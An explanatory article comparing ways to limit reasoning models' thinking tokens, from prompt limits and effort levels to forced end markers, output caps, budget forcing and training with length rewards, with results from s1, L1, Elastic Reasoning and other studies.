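# Enforcing thinking budgets in reasoning models: cutting reasoning off versus training models to keep to a budget

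## What a thinking budget is and what enforcing one means

A thinking budget is the number of tokens that an operator tells or allows a reasoning model to use to work through a request before it answers. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long stretch of working before their reply. The working helps on hard problems, but it takes time and costs money, and sometimes it never ends. Operators, the companies and developers who run these models or build products on them, can limit it in several ways, which differ considerably in what they guarantee.

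### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes the question and the text so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software, the program that runs the model and delivers its text, turns those scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

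A reasoning model produces its thinking and its answer in a single stream of tokens. The thinking comes first, usually after a marker that opens it. The model then produces an end marker, and everything after that is the answer. The end marker is a token in the model's vocabulary. Like every other token, it gets a score at each step, and the thinking stops when the software picks it, so no setting inside the model fixes the length of the thinking in advance. A model's natural length for a question is the number of thinking tokens it would use without a limit. Natural lengths vary widely, and OpenAI's guide for developers gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request.

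Natural length is largely a by-product of training. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. A correct attempt earns a reward, a wrong one earns nothing, and training makes the token choices in rewarded attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model how long to think. If longer reasoning produces more correct answers, the reasoning grows, and a reward for correctness alone does not penalize the extra length.

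Developers can train a model to keep to a thinking budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, rewarded a model for correct answers and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar stage, added after ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each prompt included an instruction to think for at most a set number of tokens, between 1,024 and 16,384. Trained budget adherence is the resulting tendency to finish near or within the stated number of tokens.

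### Why operators limit the thinking

The simplest limit would be to switch thinking off, but models then do worse on hard problems, so operators mostly want to shorten the thinking instead. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven fairly small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on programming tasks with and without thinking. The largest, Qwen3-32B, scored 25 percentage points higher with thinking on one set of competition problems and 30 points higher on another.

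Developers limit thinking partly to save money. OpenAI charges for thinking tokens as output, although its interface never shows them. Limits also reduce delay, since the model generates tokens one after another and a user might wait through ten thousand tokens of reasoning before seeing any answer.

Some runs use their whole budget on thinking and never reach an answer. Twist and colleagues gave each model 32,000 tokens for thinking and answer combined, and for several pairings of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs ended this way. About 94% of these runs contained a loop, defined as a repeating passage at least 2,000 characters long with at least three full cycles. Among the runs that used more than 16,000 tokens for thinking and still reached an answer, 99% contained no loop.

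That contrast matters because cutting off a loop loses very little, while cutting off long but productive reasoning may lose the answer. The exact rates probably do not carry over to large commercial models. The models tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the software always chose the highest-scoring token, which Twist and colleagues note may affect looping.

### Four controls

An operator can state a token limit in the prompt, for instance by asking for no more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The software passes this request along like any other text and does not count tokens, so only the model acts on it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a more elaborate version that covers a whole task, including tool use, and inserts a running countdown that the model can read as it works. Anthropic still calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap".

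How well a model keeps to such a number is its adherence error:

adherence error = (tokens used − tokens requested) / tokens requested

A positive error means the model used more tokens than requested. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to solve school mathematics problems in 256 thinking tokens. It used 433 on average, an error of (433 − 256) / 256, or +0.69. When asked to use 1,024, it averaged 735, an error of −0.28, but still exceeded 1,024 on 15.7% of the problems. The average error can therefore be negative even when many responses exceed the budget, so anyone who cares about the limit also needs to know the share of responses that exceed it.

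An effort level is a named setting, such as low, medium or high, with no token count attached. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the chosen level goes into the prompt as guidance on how much to think, so the model again controls how long it thinks. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, a guide to the company's serving software, describes a low-effort switch and warns that it doesn't cap the total number of thinking tokens. Because the operator doesn't request a number of tokens, adherence error is meaningful for an effort level only if the operator has a private target to compare against.

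*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes how software can force a model to produce the end marker. A small routine counts tokens while the model is thinking. When the count reaches the budget, the routine sets the score of every token except the end marker to minus infinity. A token with score z has a probability proportional to e<sup>z</sup>, and e<sup>−∞</sup> is zero, so only the end marker can be picked. The routine then stops changing the scores, and the model writes its answer from whatever reasoning it has produced so far.

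Hard truncation cuts off a model's reasoning at the budget by inserting the marker that ends thinking. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "budget forcing" for a family of techniques that includes hard truncation and also replacing the end marker with a word such as "Wait" to make the thinking longer. Implementations vary in how abruptly they cut. NVIDIA's lets the model exceed the budget by up to 10% to finish its sentence. vLLM, a widely used serving program, lets the operator add a phrase before the marker to tell the model that it must give the solution now (*Reasoning Outputs*).

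A control like this also works only if the software applies it. One developer was using a model to extract data from images of documents, and dense pages sent it into loops that used up all the output. The developer then tried to set a thinking budget, but reported that the software ignored it, in a forum post titled *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*.

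The last control is the total output cap, which limits the tokens used for thinking and the answer together. When the total reaches the cap, the software stops generation without inserting an end marker or giving the model a chance to answer. If the model is still thinking at that point, the response is left unfinished. OpenAI labels such responses incomplete and warns that customers may pay for thinking without receiving any visible output. It advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

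### Three meanings of "enforced"

People who say that a system enforces a budget may have any of these guarantees in mind:

- **Count:** the number of tokens never exceeds the limit.
- **Delivery:** a finished answer arrives within the limit.
- **Computation:** the limit really bounds the work that the system spends on the task.

A total output cap always keeps the token count within the limit, because the software stops generation there, but it can still leave no tokens for the answer. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a total cap of 256 tokens, the thinking used all 256 on average and the answer had none. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a similar result for the same model and cap, with 98.6% of responses reaching the limit.

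A cap also fails to guarantee a limit on the computation used for a task, because it applies to one request and a task may take many. When a model uses tools, each tool result is typically followed by a new request. Anthropic points out that each of these requests has its own cap, so the cap does not limit the total computation for the turn. An operator who retries an unfinished answer with a higher cap also uses computation on both attempts.

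A forced end marker is better at getting an answer, because it moves the model on to answering, but it does not guarantee a complete one. The budget covers only the thinking, so the operator still needs a cap on the thinking and answer combined, to stop an answer that runs too long. That cap has to be far enough above the thinking budget for the answer to fit. The marker also does not prevent further reasoning. Twist and colleagues note that even with thinking disabled from the start, a model's answer may contain text that looks like reasoning. Those tokens cost as much as any others, but a count of only the thinking tokens leaves them out.

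Neither a number in the prompt nor an effort level guarantees any of the three. Both can still achieve all three in practice if the model responds to them well, but whether models do so has to be measured.

### A worked example

The following example and its figures are invented. An operator gives a model a scheduling problem with a natural length of 6,000 thinking tokens, plus 400 tokens for the answer. The operator wants to keep the thinking within 2,000 tokens and tries each control in turn.

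| Control | Thinking tokens | Adherence error | Tokens after the thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6,000 | none | 400 | 6,400 |
| "Use at most 2,000 tokens" in the prompt | 4,500 | +1.25 | 400 | 4,900 |
| Low effort | 3,000 | +0.50 against the private target | 400 | 3,400 |
| Forced end marker at 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 900 | 2,900 |
| Total output cap of 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

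The sentence in the prompt shortens the thinking but leaves it far from the target. A model trained to keep to its budget might instead use 1,900 tokens, an error of −0.05, and reach its own conclusion before answering. The adherence error does not measure whether 1,900 tokens are enough to solve a problem on which the model normally spends 6,000.

At low effort, the model's reasoning is half its usual length. The operator can't know beforehand that the reasoning will take 3,000 tokens, and the next problem may take 300 or 5,000.

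The forced end marker comes when the model has done a third of its usual working and compared only some of the possible schedules. In this case, the model spends 500 tokens of the answer section comparing a few more, then gives a schedule in another 400. The thinking budget is met exactly, but the operator pays for 2,900 tokens, including the 900 in the answer section. The schedule may be right or wrong, and the model may not mention that the comparison was incomplete.

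Under the total output cap, the model stops at the same point in its reasoning, and the operator receives nothing usable even though the adherence error is zero. If the operator then raises the cap to 8,000 tokens and sends the problem again, the second run ends naturally at 6,400 tokens. Together the two runs use 8,400 tokens, 2,000 more than a single run with no limit.

### Where the positions part

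There are three views on how best to limit a model's thinking. Some people favor using software to stop or prolong it from outside, arguing that only software can guarantee a token count. Others favor training models to finish within a given budget, so that the reasoning reaches a conclusion without being cut off. A third group favors setting an effort level and letting the model decide how much to think about each problem. The three groups disagree about whether models keep to the budgets they are told, about how cutting reasoning off affects correctness, honesty and stated confidence, and about whether limiting tokens limits computation at all.

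## The case for stopping or prolonging the reasoning from outside

People who favor controlling a model's thinking from outside point out that the serving software picks every token, so it can end the thinking at any point. For example, it can force the end marker at token 2,000 on every question, including those that would have sent the model into a loop. A model trained to keep to a budget may still exceed it on some questions.

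The method also requires no retraining, and an operator can choose a different budget for each request. Anyone who can see the thinking can check whether it stayed within the limit by counting the tokens between the two markers. That would quickly expose a fault like the one the vLLM user reported, where the software ignored the budget. Checking whether a model has learned to keep to a budget is harder, because it takes a test on many questions, and the result may not hold for other kinds of question.

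NVIDIA recommends that customers use the low-effort switch when shorter reasoning would be welcome but isn't critical, and the forced limit when they need strict control. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) enforced their limits in software because earlier work had found that models often ignore a limit in the prompt, or do worse when they get one.

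However, the operator needs control of the software that runs the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but a customer of a closed commercial model can use only the limits the provider offers. The guarantee also covers only the length of the reasoning. The software can't detect whether the model was close to an answer, so developers have looked for ways to make the stop less abrupt.

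### A forced stop in practice

In NVIDIA's version of the forced end marker, the operator specifies which strings open and close the model's thinking, since these vary by model. Each request can have its own budget. Operators can also have the software add text after the marker, such as "Final answer:", which makes the model less likely to keep reasoning.

The extra 10% that NVIDIA allows for finishing a sentence means that thinking can exceed the requested budget. With the 128-token budget in one of NVIDIA's examples, it could run to about 141 tokens. An operator who has to stay below 2,000 tokens would need to request about 1,800. NVIDIA describes the 10% as an empirical value with minimal impact on performance, but gives no figures in its guide.

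NVIDIA's budget control also doesn't work with SGLang, another serving program, or with other tools for structured generation, which force a model's output into a fixed format that software can read. A developer who needs both a thinking budget and a fixed format has to get one of them another way.

### Gentler ways to stop

A forced end-of-thinking marker can interrupt a calculation. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) first made the marker more likely by raising its score and that of the line break when the thinking reached about 95% of the budget. If the model had still not stopped at the limit, their software forced a line break and then the marker.

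A small rise in a token's score, z, has a large effect because the token's probability is proportional to e<sup>z</sup>. Adding 3 to the score, for example, multiplies the token's odds by about 20. In the middle of a sum, the marker's odds might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is still very unlikely. At the end of a step, they might rise from 1:10 to 2:1. The model therefore tends to stop where it was already close to stopping.

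Software can also insert words that prompt the model to answer, as vLLM's optional phrase before the marker does. Sun and colleagues set a single token limit for the thinking and the answer, and warned the model in the prompt that it might be interrupted. At 25 tokens before the limit, the software inserted "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:" and let the model complete the sentence with the remaining tokens. Across 30 open models and two sets of mathematics problems, inserting this message gave better accuracy than stopping the model at the limit.

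Simply stopping is an easy method to beat, though, because it caps total output and yields no answer unless the model has already given one. The advantage also lasted only until the budget was large enough for the two accuracy curves to meet or cross. Twenty-five tokens is enough for a number or a short expression, but not for a computer program or a letter.

A model's accuracy when it is cut off also depends on what it has written by then. Sun and colleagues asked models to give a quick answer first and then check it, instead of working step by step as usual. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a limit of 175 tokens, the reasoning model Sky-T1 scored 83.7% this way and 58.5% step by step. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained much less, scoring 67.4% against 65.1%, perhaps because it did some of its ordinary thinking before following the requested format.

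In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) keep the model informed of its remaining budget as it reasons. A separate model estimates how hard the question is, and the software uses that estimate to set a deadline in tokens. Every 250 tokens, or at half the deadline if that is sooner, the software interrupts the thinking and inserts a sentence with the number of tokens used and the number left. It also searches the text for an answer in the agreed format and stops if it finds one. At the deadline, it inserts a sentence stating that time has run out and accepts only text in the answer format.

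Pu and colleagues compared this with an unannounced cut that also forced an answer, so the comparison is a better test of whether warnings help. They used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, ZebraLogic has logic puzzles, GPQA tests advanced science, and DUMB500 is a set of deliberately easy questions that they wrote themselves.

| Question set | Accuracy, unannounced cut | Accuracy, reminders | Tokens, unannounced cut | Tokens, reminders |
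|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1,938 | 1,590 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1,254 | 1,368 |
| GPQA | 0.20 | 0.21 | 922 | 1,279 |
| DUMB500 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 377 | 447 |

The reminders helped a lot on the easy questions, where the model scored only 0.58 and used 3,570 tokens without any limit. On the other sets the reminders made little difference, and the GPQA scores are hard to interpret because guessing among four options would give 0.25. Pu and colleagues emphasize a looser measure that counts a question as solved if any of ten attempts is right. By that measure the reminders also did better on MATH500, 0.87 against 0.82, but the accuracy in the table matters more to an operator who shows users a single answer. The model also read its deadline in the prompt at the start, so the reminders may not account for all of the gain on easy questions.

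### The s1 experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues used outside control both to shorten thinking and to lengthen it. They wanted the simplest way to get a model whose accuracy rises as it thinks longer. They began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted items and most of the questions that ordinary Qwen2.5 models could solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long reasoning.

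The resulting training set, s1K, has 1,000 questions. An automatic grader judged 53.6% of its answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate the examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

Budget forcing then controlled how long the new model, s1-32B, spent thinking. It prolonged the thinking by replacing the end marker with a continuation cue, a word such as "Wait". In one example, the model was about to finish after counting two r's in "raspberry". After the cue, it reread the question, counted again and found three.

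Muennighoff and colleagues compared ways of controlling length on AIME24, 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students. They ran each method several times with different amounts of thinking and calculated three measures. Control is the share of runs in which the thinking stayed within the set limits. Performance is the best accuracy in any run. Scaling is the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens, taken over every pair of runs. For runs of a and b tokens, where b is larger and f is accuracy, the slope is

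(f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

For example, if a run of 2,000 tokens scored 40% and a run of 4,000 scored 50%, the slope would be 5 percentage points per thousand tokens. A positive average slope means longer runs tended to do better.

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, with budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
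| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Step limit in the prompt, with budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think for a short or a long time | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the thinking is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

The prompts failed to control the length of the reasoning. The model couldn't count tokens reliably, even after training to do so. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, with each step meant to be about 100 tokens, the model wrote a few long steps or many short ones, and the total length hardly changed.

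The table is good evidence that software can control length, but weaker evidence for its accuracy. Budget forcing scores 100% on control because it enforces the limit. The other control scores come from five runs each, or only two for the short-or-long prompt, so 40% means two runs out of five. Budget forcing achieved its best accuracy in runs with inserted cues, which the prompt-only methods didn't have. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model by imitation, so its failure to count doesn't show whether a reward for keeping to a length, like the one Aggarwal and Welleck used, would have worked.

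The main result is on AIME24, where s1-32B scored 50.0% (15 correct answers) without intervention. When the software blocked its attempts to stop two, four or six times, its best score was 56.7% (17 correct answers), at 7,320 thinking tokens. The gains had levelled off by six blocked attempts.

Two problems out of 30 is weak evidence. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model trained on s1K with one trained on the full set of 59,000 questions, the models' AIME24 scores differed by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −13.3 to 20.0 points. That interval is for a different comparison, but it suggests how imprecise a 30-problem test is.

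Scores changed less on larger question sets. With two cues, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 57.6% to 59.6%, a gain of four questions, while the score on MATH500 stayed at 93.0%. The cue itself seems to matter, since GPQA Diamond fell to 55.1% and MATH500 to 90.2% when the software blocked the end marker twice without adding a word.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a very high cap of around 30,000 thinking tokens slightly improved scores, because it let a model stuck in an endless loop give its best guess.

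### Prolonging the reasoning much further

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used well over six continuation cues. They tested three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24. In their main protocol, the software replaced the end marker with "Wait" a chosen number of times, and the only limit on thinking was the model's maximum of 32,000 tokens.

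Accuracy rose at first and then fell as thinking got longer. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally used 385 thinking tokens on average and scored 82.2%. It scored 87.3% when cues raised the average to 1,100 tokens, but only 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The other combinations of model and question set followed the same general pattern. The early gain agrees with the s1 result, and Muennighoff and colleagues might have seen the later loss if they had extended the reasoning further.

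In a separate protocol, the software kept adding "Wait" until the thinking reached a set length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and then ended it. Ghosal and colleagues report that accuracy declined as the set length increased, and they attribute this to overthinking.

However, this protocol mixes two interventions, because it also cuts the model off when it reaches the token count, even mid-calculation. In one example, the model is asked to simplify √242. With 256 tokens, it correctly answers 11√2. With 2,048 tokens, it doubts itself and starts to factor the number again, but is cut off at "242 = 2 *" and answers 2. The doubt wasted tokens, but the cutoff probably caused the wrong answer. The main protocol lets the model finish each stretch of thinking, so it gives better evidence about the effect of prolonging the reasoning.

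Li and colleagues found that even one cue can do harm outside mathematics, in this case to translation. Their software inserted a single "wait" when a model first tried to stop, which often added more than 100 to 200 tokens of thinking. They tested eight models at two budgets and scored the translations on four quality measures. The cue lowered 55 of the 64 resulting scores. That is lopsided, although the scores aren't independent, since all four measures grade the same translations, and the count doesn't show how much the scores changed. This may be because a model that redoes a sum can find a definite error, while a second look at an adequate translation mostly turns up alternatives.

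Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether cues would work better on models trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) excluded budget forcing from their comparison of ways to extend thinking because, they said, it hurts the performance of reasoning models.

### How extra thinking can replace a right answer

A model bases its answer on all of its thinking, including whatever came after a correct result. "Wait" usually comes before an objection or correction, so the model is likely to continue with one whether or not it has made a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues give an example about the profit on a house, in which the model first works out the intended answer, $70,000. It still gives that answer after 5,000 tokens of interrupted thinking, but after 12,000 tokens it answers −$10,000.

 

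Whether a cue pays off depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a cue corrects a share *a* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. If the model's accuracy is *p*, the cue helps only when

(1 − p) × a > p × b

At 50% accuracy, the cue improves the score if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 82.2%, the correction rate has to be more than 4.6 times the spoiling rate, and at 93%, more than 13 times. This fits the results in s1, where two cues helped slightly on AIME24 and GPQA Diamond but did nothing on MATH500, where the model already answered nearly all the questions correctly.

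With constant rates, though, accuracy would move steadily toward a fixed level and stay there, rather than rise to 87.3% and then drop to 70.3%. Either later cues are more likely than early ones to make correct answers wrong, or cues take longer to make correct answers wrong than to correct wrong ones.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in accuracy to how varied the model's answers are. After each cue, they stopped the thinking, sampled many answers from it and measured their entropy, which is zero if all the answers are the same and rises as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model scored without cues.

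They illustrate the idea with a simplified model in which an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ<sub>π</sub>², and the reward is another bell curve with variance σ<sub>r</sub>², centered on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centers and v = σ<sub>π</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>², then

expected reward = e<sup>−d²/2v</sup> / √(2πv)

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives a maximum at v = d². For example, if the reward variance is 1 and the model's typical answer is 3 units off, an answer variance of 1 gives an expected reward of 0.030. The expected reward rises to 0.081 at an answer variance of 8, because some answers now land near the target, and falls to 0.038 at a variance of 99, because most of them land far away. If the model is already centered on the best answer, the same three variances give expected rewards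 of 0.28, 0.13 and 0.04, so any extra spread lowers the reward.

From this, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion and not a sign of better reasoning. That goes further than their evidence, because entropy and accuracy changed together and nobody varied the entropy while holding the reasoning fixed. Correcting a mistake could also make the sampled answers more varied for a while. For someone who only needs correct answers, a rise in accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% is a gain whatever its cause. Knowing when to stop is difficult in practice, since the best length was around 1,100 tokens on one question set and around 5,000 on another.

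### Why a minimum is harder to enforce than a maximum

Software can enforce a minimum number of thinking tokens as exactly as a maximum, by blocking the end marker until the count is high enough, but it can't make the extra tokens useful. Forcing the end marker makes the model move on to an answer, as it normally does after thinking, whereas blocking the marker makes it continue reasoning that it was about to finish, and it may have nothing to add. Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

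The two limits also affect different questions, since a maximum applies when the model runs long and a minimum when it finishes early. The resampling experiment in s1 suggests that a minimum interferes most with answers that are already likely to be right. The software generated outputs repeatedly until the thinking was short enough, which took an average of 655 attempts per question at a limit of 3,500 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model reasons briefly when it has the right approach from the start, and at length when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack.

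The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, also limits how high a minimum on thinking can be set. When Muennighoff and colleagues prompted s1-32B to use up to 512 steps, it overran the window on 12 of the 30 AIME24 problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Other ways to spend extra tokens

An operator with tokens to spare can use them without overriding the model's decision to stop. Ghosal and colleagues divided the same budget among independent attempts and took the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for about 40 attempts of normal length, the smallest model scored about 10 points higher than with a single attempt. Using those tokens to prolong its reasoning with "Wait" lowered its score by about 12 points. Voting works only when software can compare the answers, as it can with numbers, so it is hard to apply to essays or long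 programs. It also doesn't replace reasoning ability. In s1, voting over as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model never matched s1-32B.

For translation, Li and colleagues had more success with a second pass. The model translated without thinking, then revised its draft with a thinking budget. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, revising without thinking left the translation about as good or worse, while 500 or 1,000 thinking tokens improved it. Because the drafts were written without thinking, these results don't show that two passes beat a single pass with thinking.

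Aghajohari and colleagues prolonged the thinking by hiding most of it from the model. Their software lets the model think for a fixed stretch, such as 8,000 tokens, then clears the context and restarts with the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the thinking and the last half of the stretch. With this method, the results of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no special training kept improving on two years of AIME problems in tests of up to 128,000 tokens, whereas with ordinary thinking they stopped improving at about 32,000. The researchers suggest that the model ends its thinking less readily because it can't see how much it has already written. The method is less suited to tasks such as crosswords, where clearing the context can delete words the model has already found.

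## The case for training models to keep to a budget

People who favor training want the model to reach a conclusion within the budget, so that its reasoning doesn't have to be cut off. If the prompt states the budget and the model has been trained to work within budgets of that size, it can plan its reasoning to fit. With 1,000 tokens, it might pick a short method, skip a second check and start its conclusion at around token 900.

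Aggarwal and Welleck argue that budget forcing often cuts reasoning off in the middle of a step and that repeated continuation cues lead to rigid patterns of reasoning. An operator can still use a forced end marker as a backstop for a trained model, and some of the researchers who favor training do this. Their results are harder to interpret, because they may be partly due to the forced end marker rather than the training.

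### Putting length into the reward

Reinforcement learning normally rewards only correct answers. To make the L1 models, Aggarwal and Welleck also charged the model for missing a stated length. They took about 40,000 mathematics questions and added an instruction to each, such as "Think for 1,500 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They scored every attempt as

reward = C − α × |target − tokens used|

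where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. The token count covers the whole response, so the target includes the answer as well as the thinking.

Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and the model gives a correct answer after 3,000. The reward is 1 − 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.7. A correct answer of exactly 2,000 tokens would have earned 1, and a wrong one would have earned 0. A correct answer scores worse than a wrong answer of the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correctness almost always matters more than length.

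The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, so of two correct attempts it favors the one closer to the target.

This formula charges for stopping early as well as for running long. A model that solves an easy problem in 500 tokens loses 0.45 if the target was 2,000, which encourages padding. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, for operators who want a ceiling. They started from the first version, L1-Exact, and changed the reward to

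reward = C × clip(α × (target − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. They give the value of α only for the first formula. If it is the same here, a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the target earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, one on target earns 0.5, and one 1,000 tokens under earns 0.8. A correct answer more than 1,667 tokens over earns nothing. Every wrong answer also earns nothing, whatever its length, so problems that the model never solves can't teach it to be brief.

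Both versions start from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to reason about mathematics. The first stage took 700 training steps and the second 120. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* describes reusing both rewards, with about 300 steps on the exact version and then about 100 on the maximum version.

### How well L1 worked

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average response length was within about 3% of the target. The root-mean-square error, in which overshoots and undershoots don't cancel out, was 18%, or roughly 370 tokens on a target of 2,000. Another 500 training steps cut this error to 10%, but accuracy at the longer targets fell slightly. An operator with a strict limit would still need a safety margin or a forced stop.

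Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with the s1 method of budget forcing, which they applied to DeepScaleR. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher and was more than twice as accurate as budget forcing. The advantage shrank as the budget grew.

The L1 paper attributes L1's advantage over a cut-off DeepScaleR partly to L1 finishing its reasoning and partly to its practice at short reasoning. The comparison can't separate the two, because DeepScaleR had trained with up to 24,000 tokens of context and had encountered nothing like a cut at 512. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained to reason briefly, without a stated budget, and then cut off at the same points.

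There is some evidence that L1 reasons differently when the budget is small. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token outputs. L1-Max also averaged 46.2% on four mathematics sets using around 720 tokens, while a non-reasoning model of the same size averaged 41.0% using slightly more tokens.

One of their examples shows how a short budget can leave an error uncorrected. The problem asks for the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers, which is 540. With a target of 512 tokens, the model set the problem up correctly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave a final answer of about 625.6. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it found 540. The short response reached its own conclusion, as supporters of training want, but the conclusion was wrong because of a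 slip that a second look might have caught.

### Practice at being cut off

Developers can also train a model to answer after its reasoning is cut off. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets separate token budgets for the thinking and the answer. If the thinking reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model uses the tokens reserved for the answer.

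They used the same procedure during training, with 1,000 tokens for each part and a reward for the result. The prompt never mentions a budget, so the model can't plan around a particular number. It can only learn to do the useful work early and to answer from incomplete reasoning. Training took 200 steps, fewer than a third of what L1-Exact needed, and the trained model also worked at thinking budgets that weren't used in training.

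Xu and colleagues then tested which part had improved. They let the original DeepScaleR model or their trained version write the thinking, and let either of them write the answer. These are the percentages of AIME 2024 problems solved with 1,000 tokens for the answer:

| Who wrote the thinking | Who wrote the answer | 500 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.1 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
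| Trained | Original | 3.5 | 7.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| Original | Trained | 10.8 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Trained | Trained | 13.5 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 27.9 |

With 500 thinking tokens, using the trained model only to write the answer produced 8.7 of the 11.4 points gained. An answer section of 1,000 tokens has room for much more working, and the trained model's answers on AIME grew slightly longer as the thinking budget fell. The model may therefore have learned partly to keep solving the problem in the answer section. That is useful to an operator who counts both thinking and answer tokens, but it isn't better planning within the thinking budget.

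The programming results make a stronger case for training. DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open model for writing code, scored below 10% on LiveCodeBench problems at budgets under 4,000 tokens, even with tokens reserved for the answer. After training to keep to a budget, it scored 37.3% with 1,000 tokens each for thinking and the answer, and 47.0% with 4,000 for thinking. An unfinished program usually fails its tests, so inserting a marker to end the reasoning helps very little if the model has had no practice at finishing within a budget.

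Xu and colleagues also tested the models without a limit. The programming model scored 58.4%, against 58.1% before training, and used 37% fewer tokens. The mathematics model scored 35.0% on AIME 2024, down from 41.0% before training. After a second round of training with 3,000 thinking tokens, scores fell slightly at all four budgets in the table.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model to handle having its reasoning cut off. A late training stage included examples whose reasoning NVIDIA had cut abruptly to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, while keeping the original final answer. Without these examples, the model had shown two faults when software forced the end marker. It wrote longer answers to make up for the lost thinking, and at short budgets it often produced a second end marker, as though it were still thinking. NVIDIA found that both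 faults disappeared after it added the truncated examples.

Each example in this recipe pairs truncated reasoning with an answer that came from the full reasoning, so the model learns to give answers that the truncated reasoning may not support. NVIDIA kept the method despite this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes truncating a random 3% of reasoning traces to various budgets, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents budget control as a feature of the whole model family, although the end marker is still inserted from outside the model.

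### Tagged examples and signals along the way

If the prompt states the budget only once, the model may have generated thousands of tokens by the time the budget matters. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BudgetThinker* that the model needs reminders. At each eighth of the budget, their software inserts a special token that marks the fraction remaining. Pu and colleagues did something similar with ordinary sentences and no training, whereas Wen and colleagues added the special tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model to interpret them.

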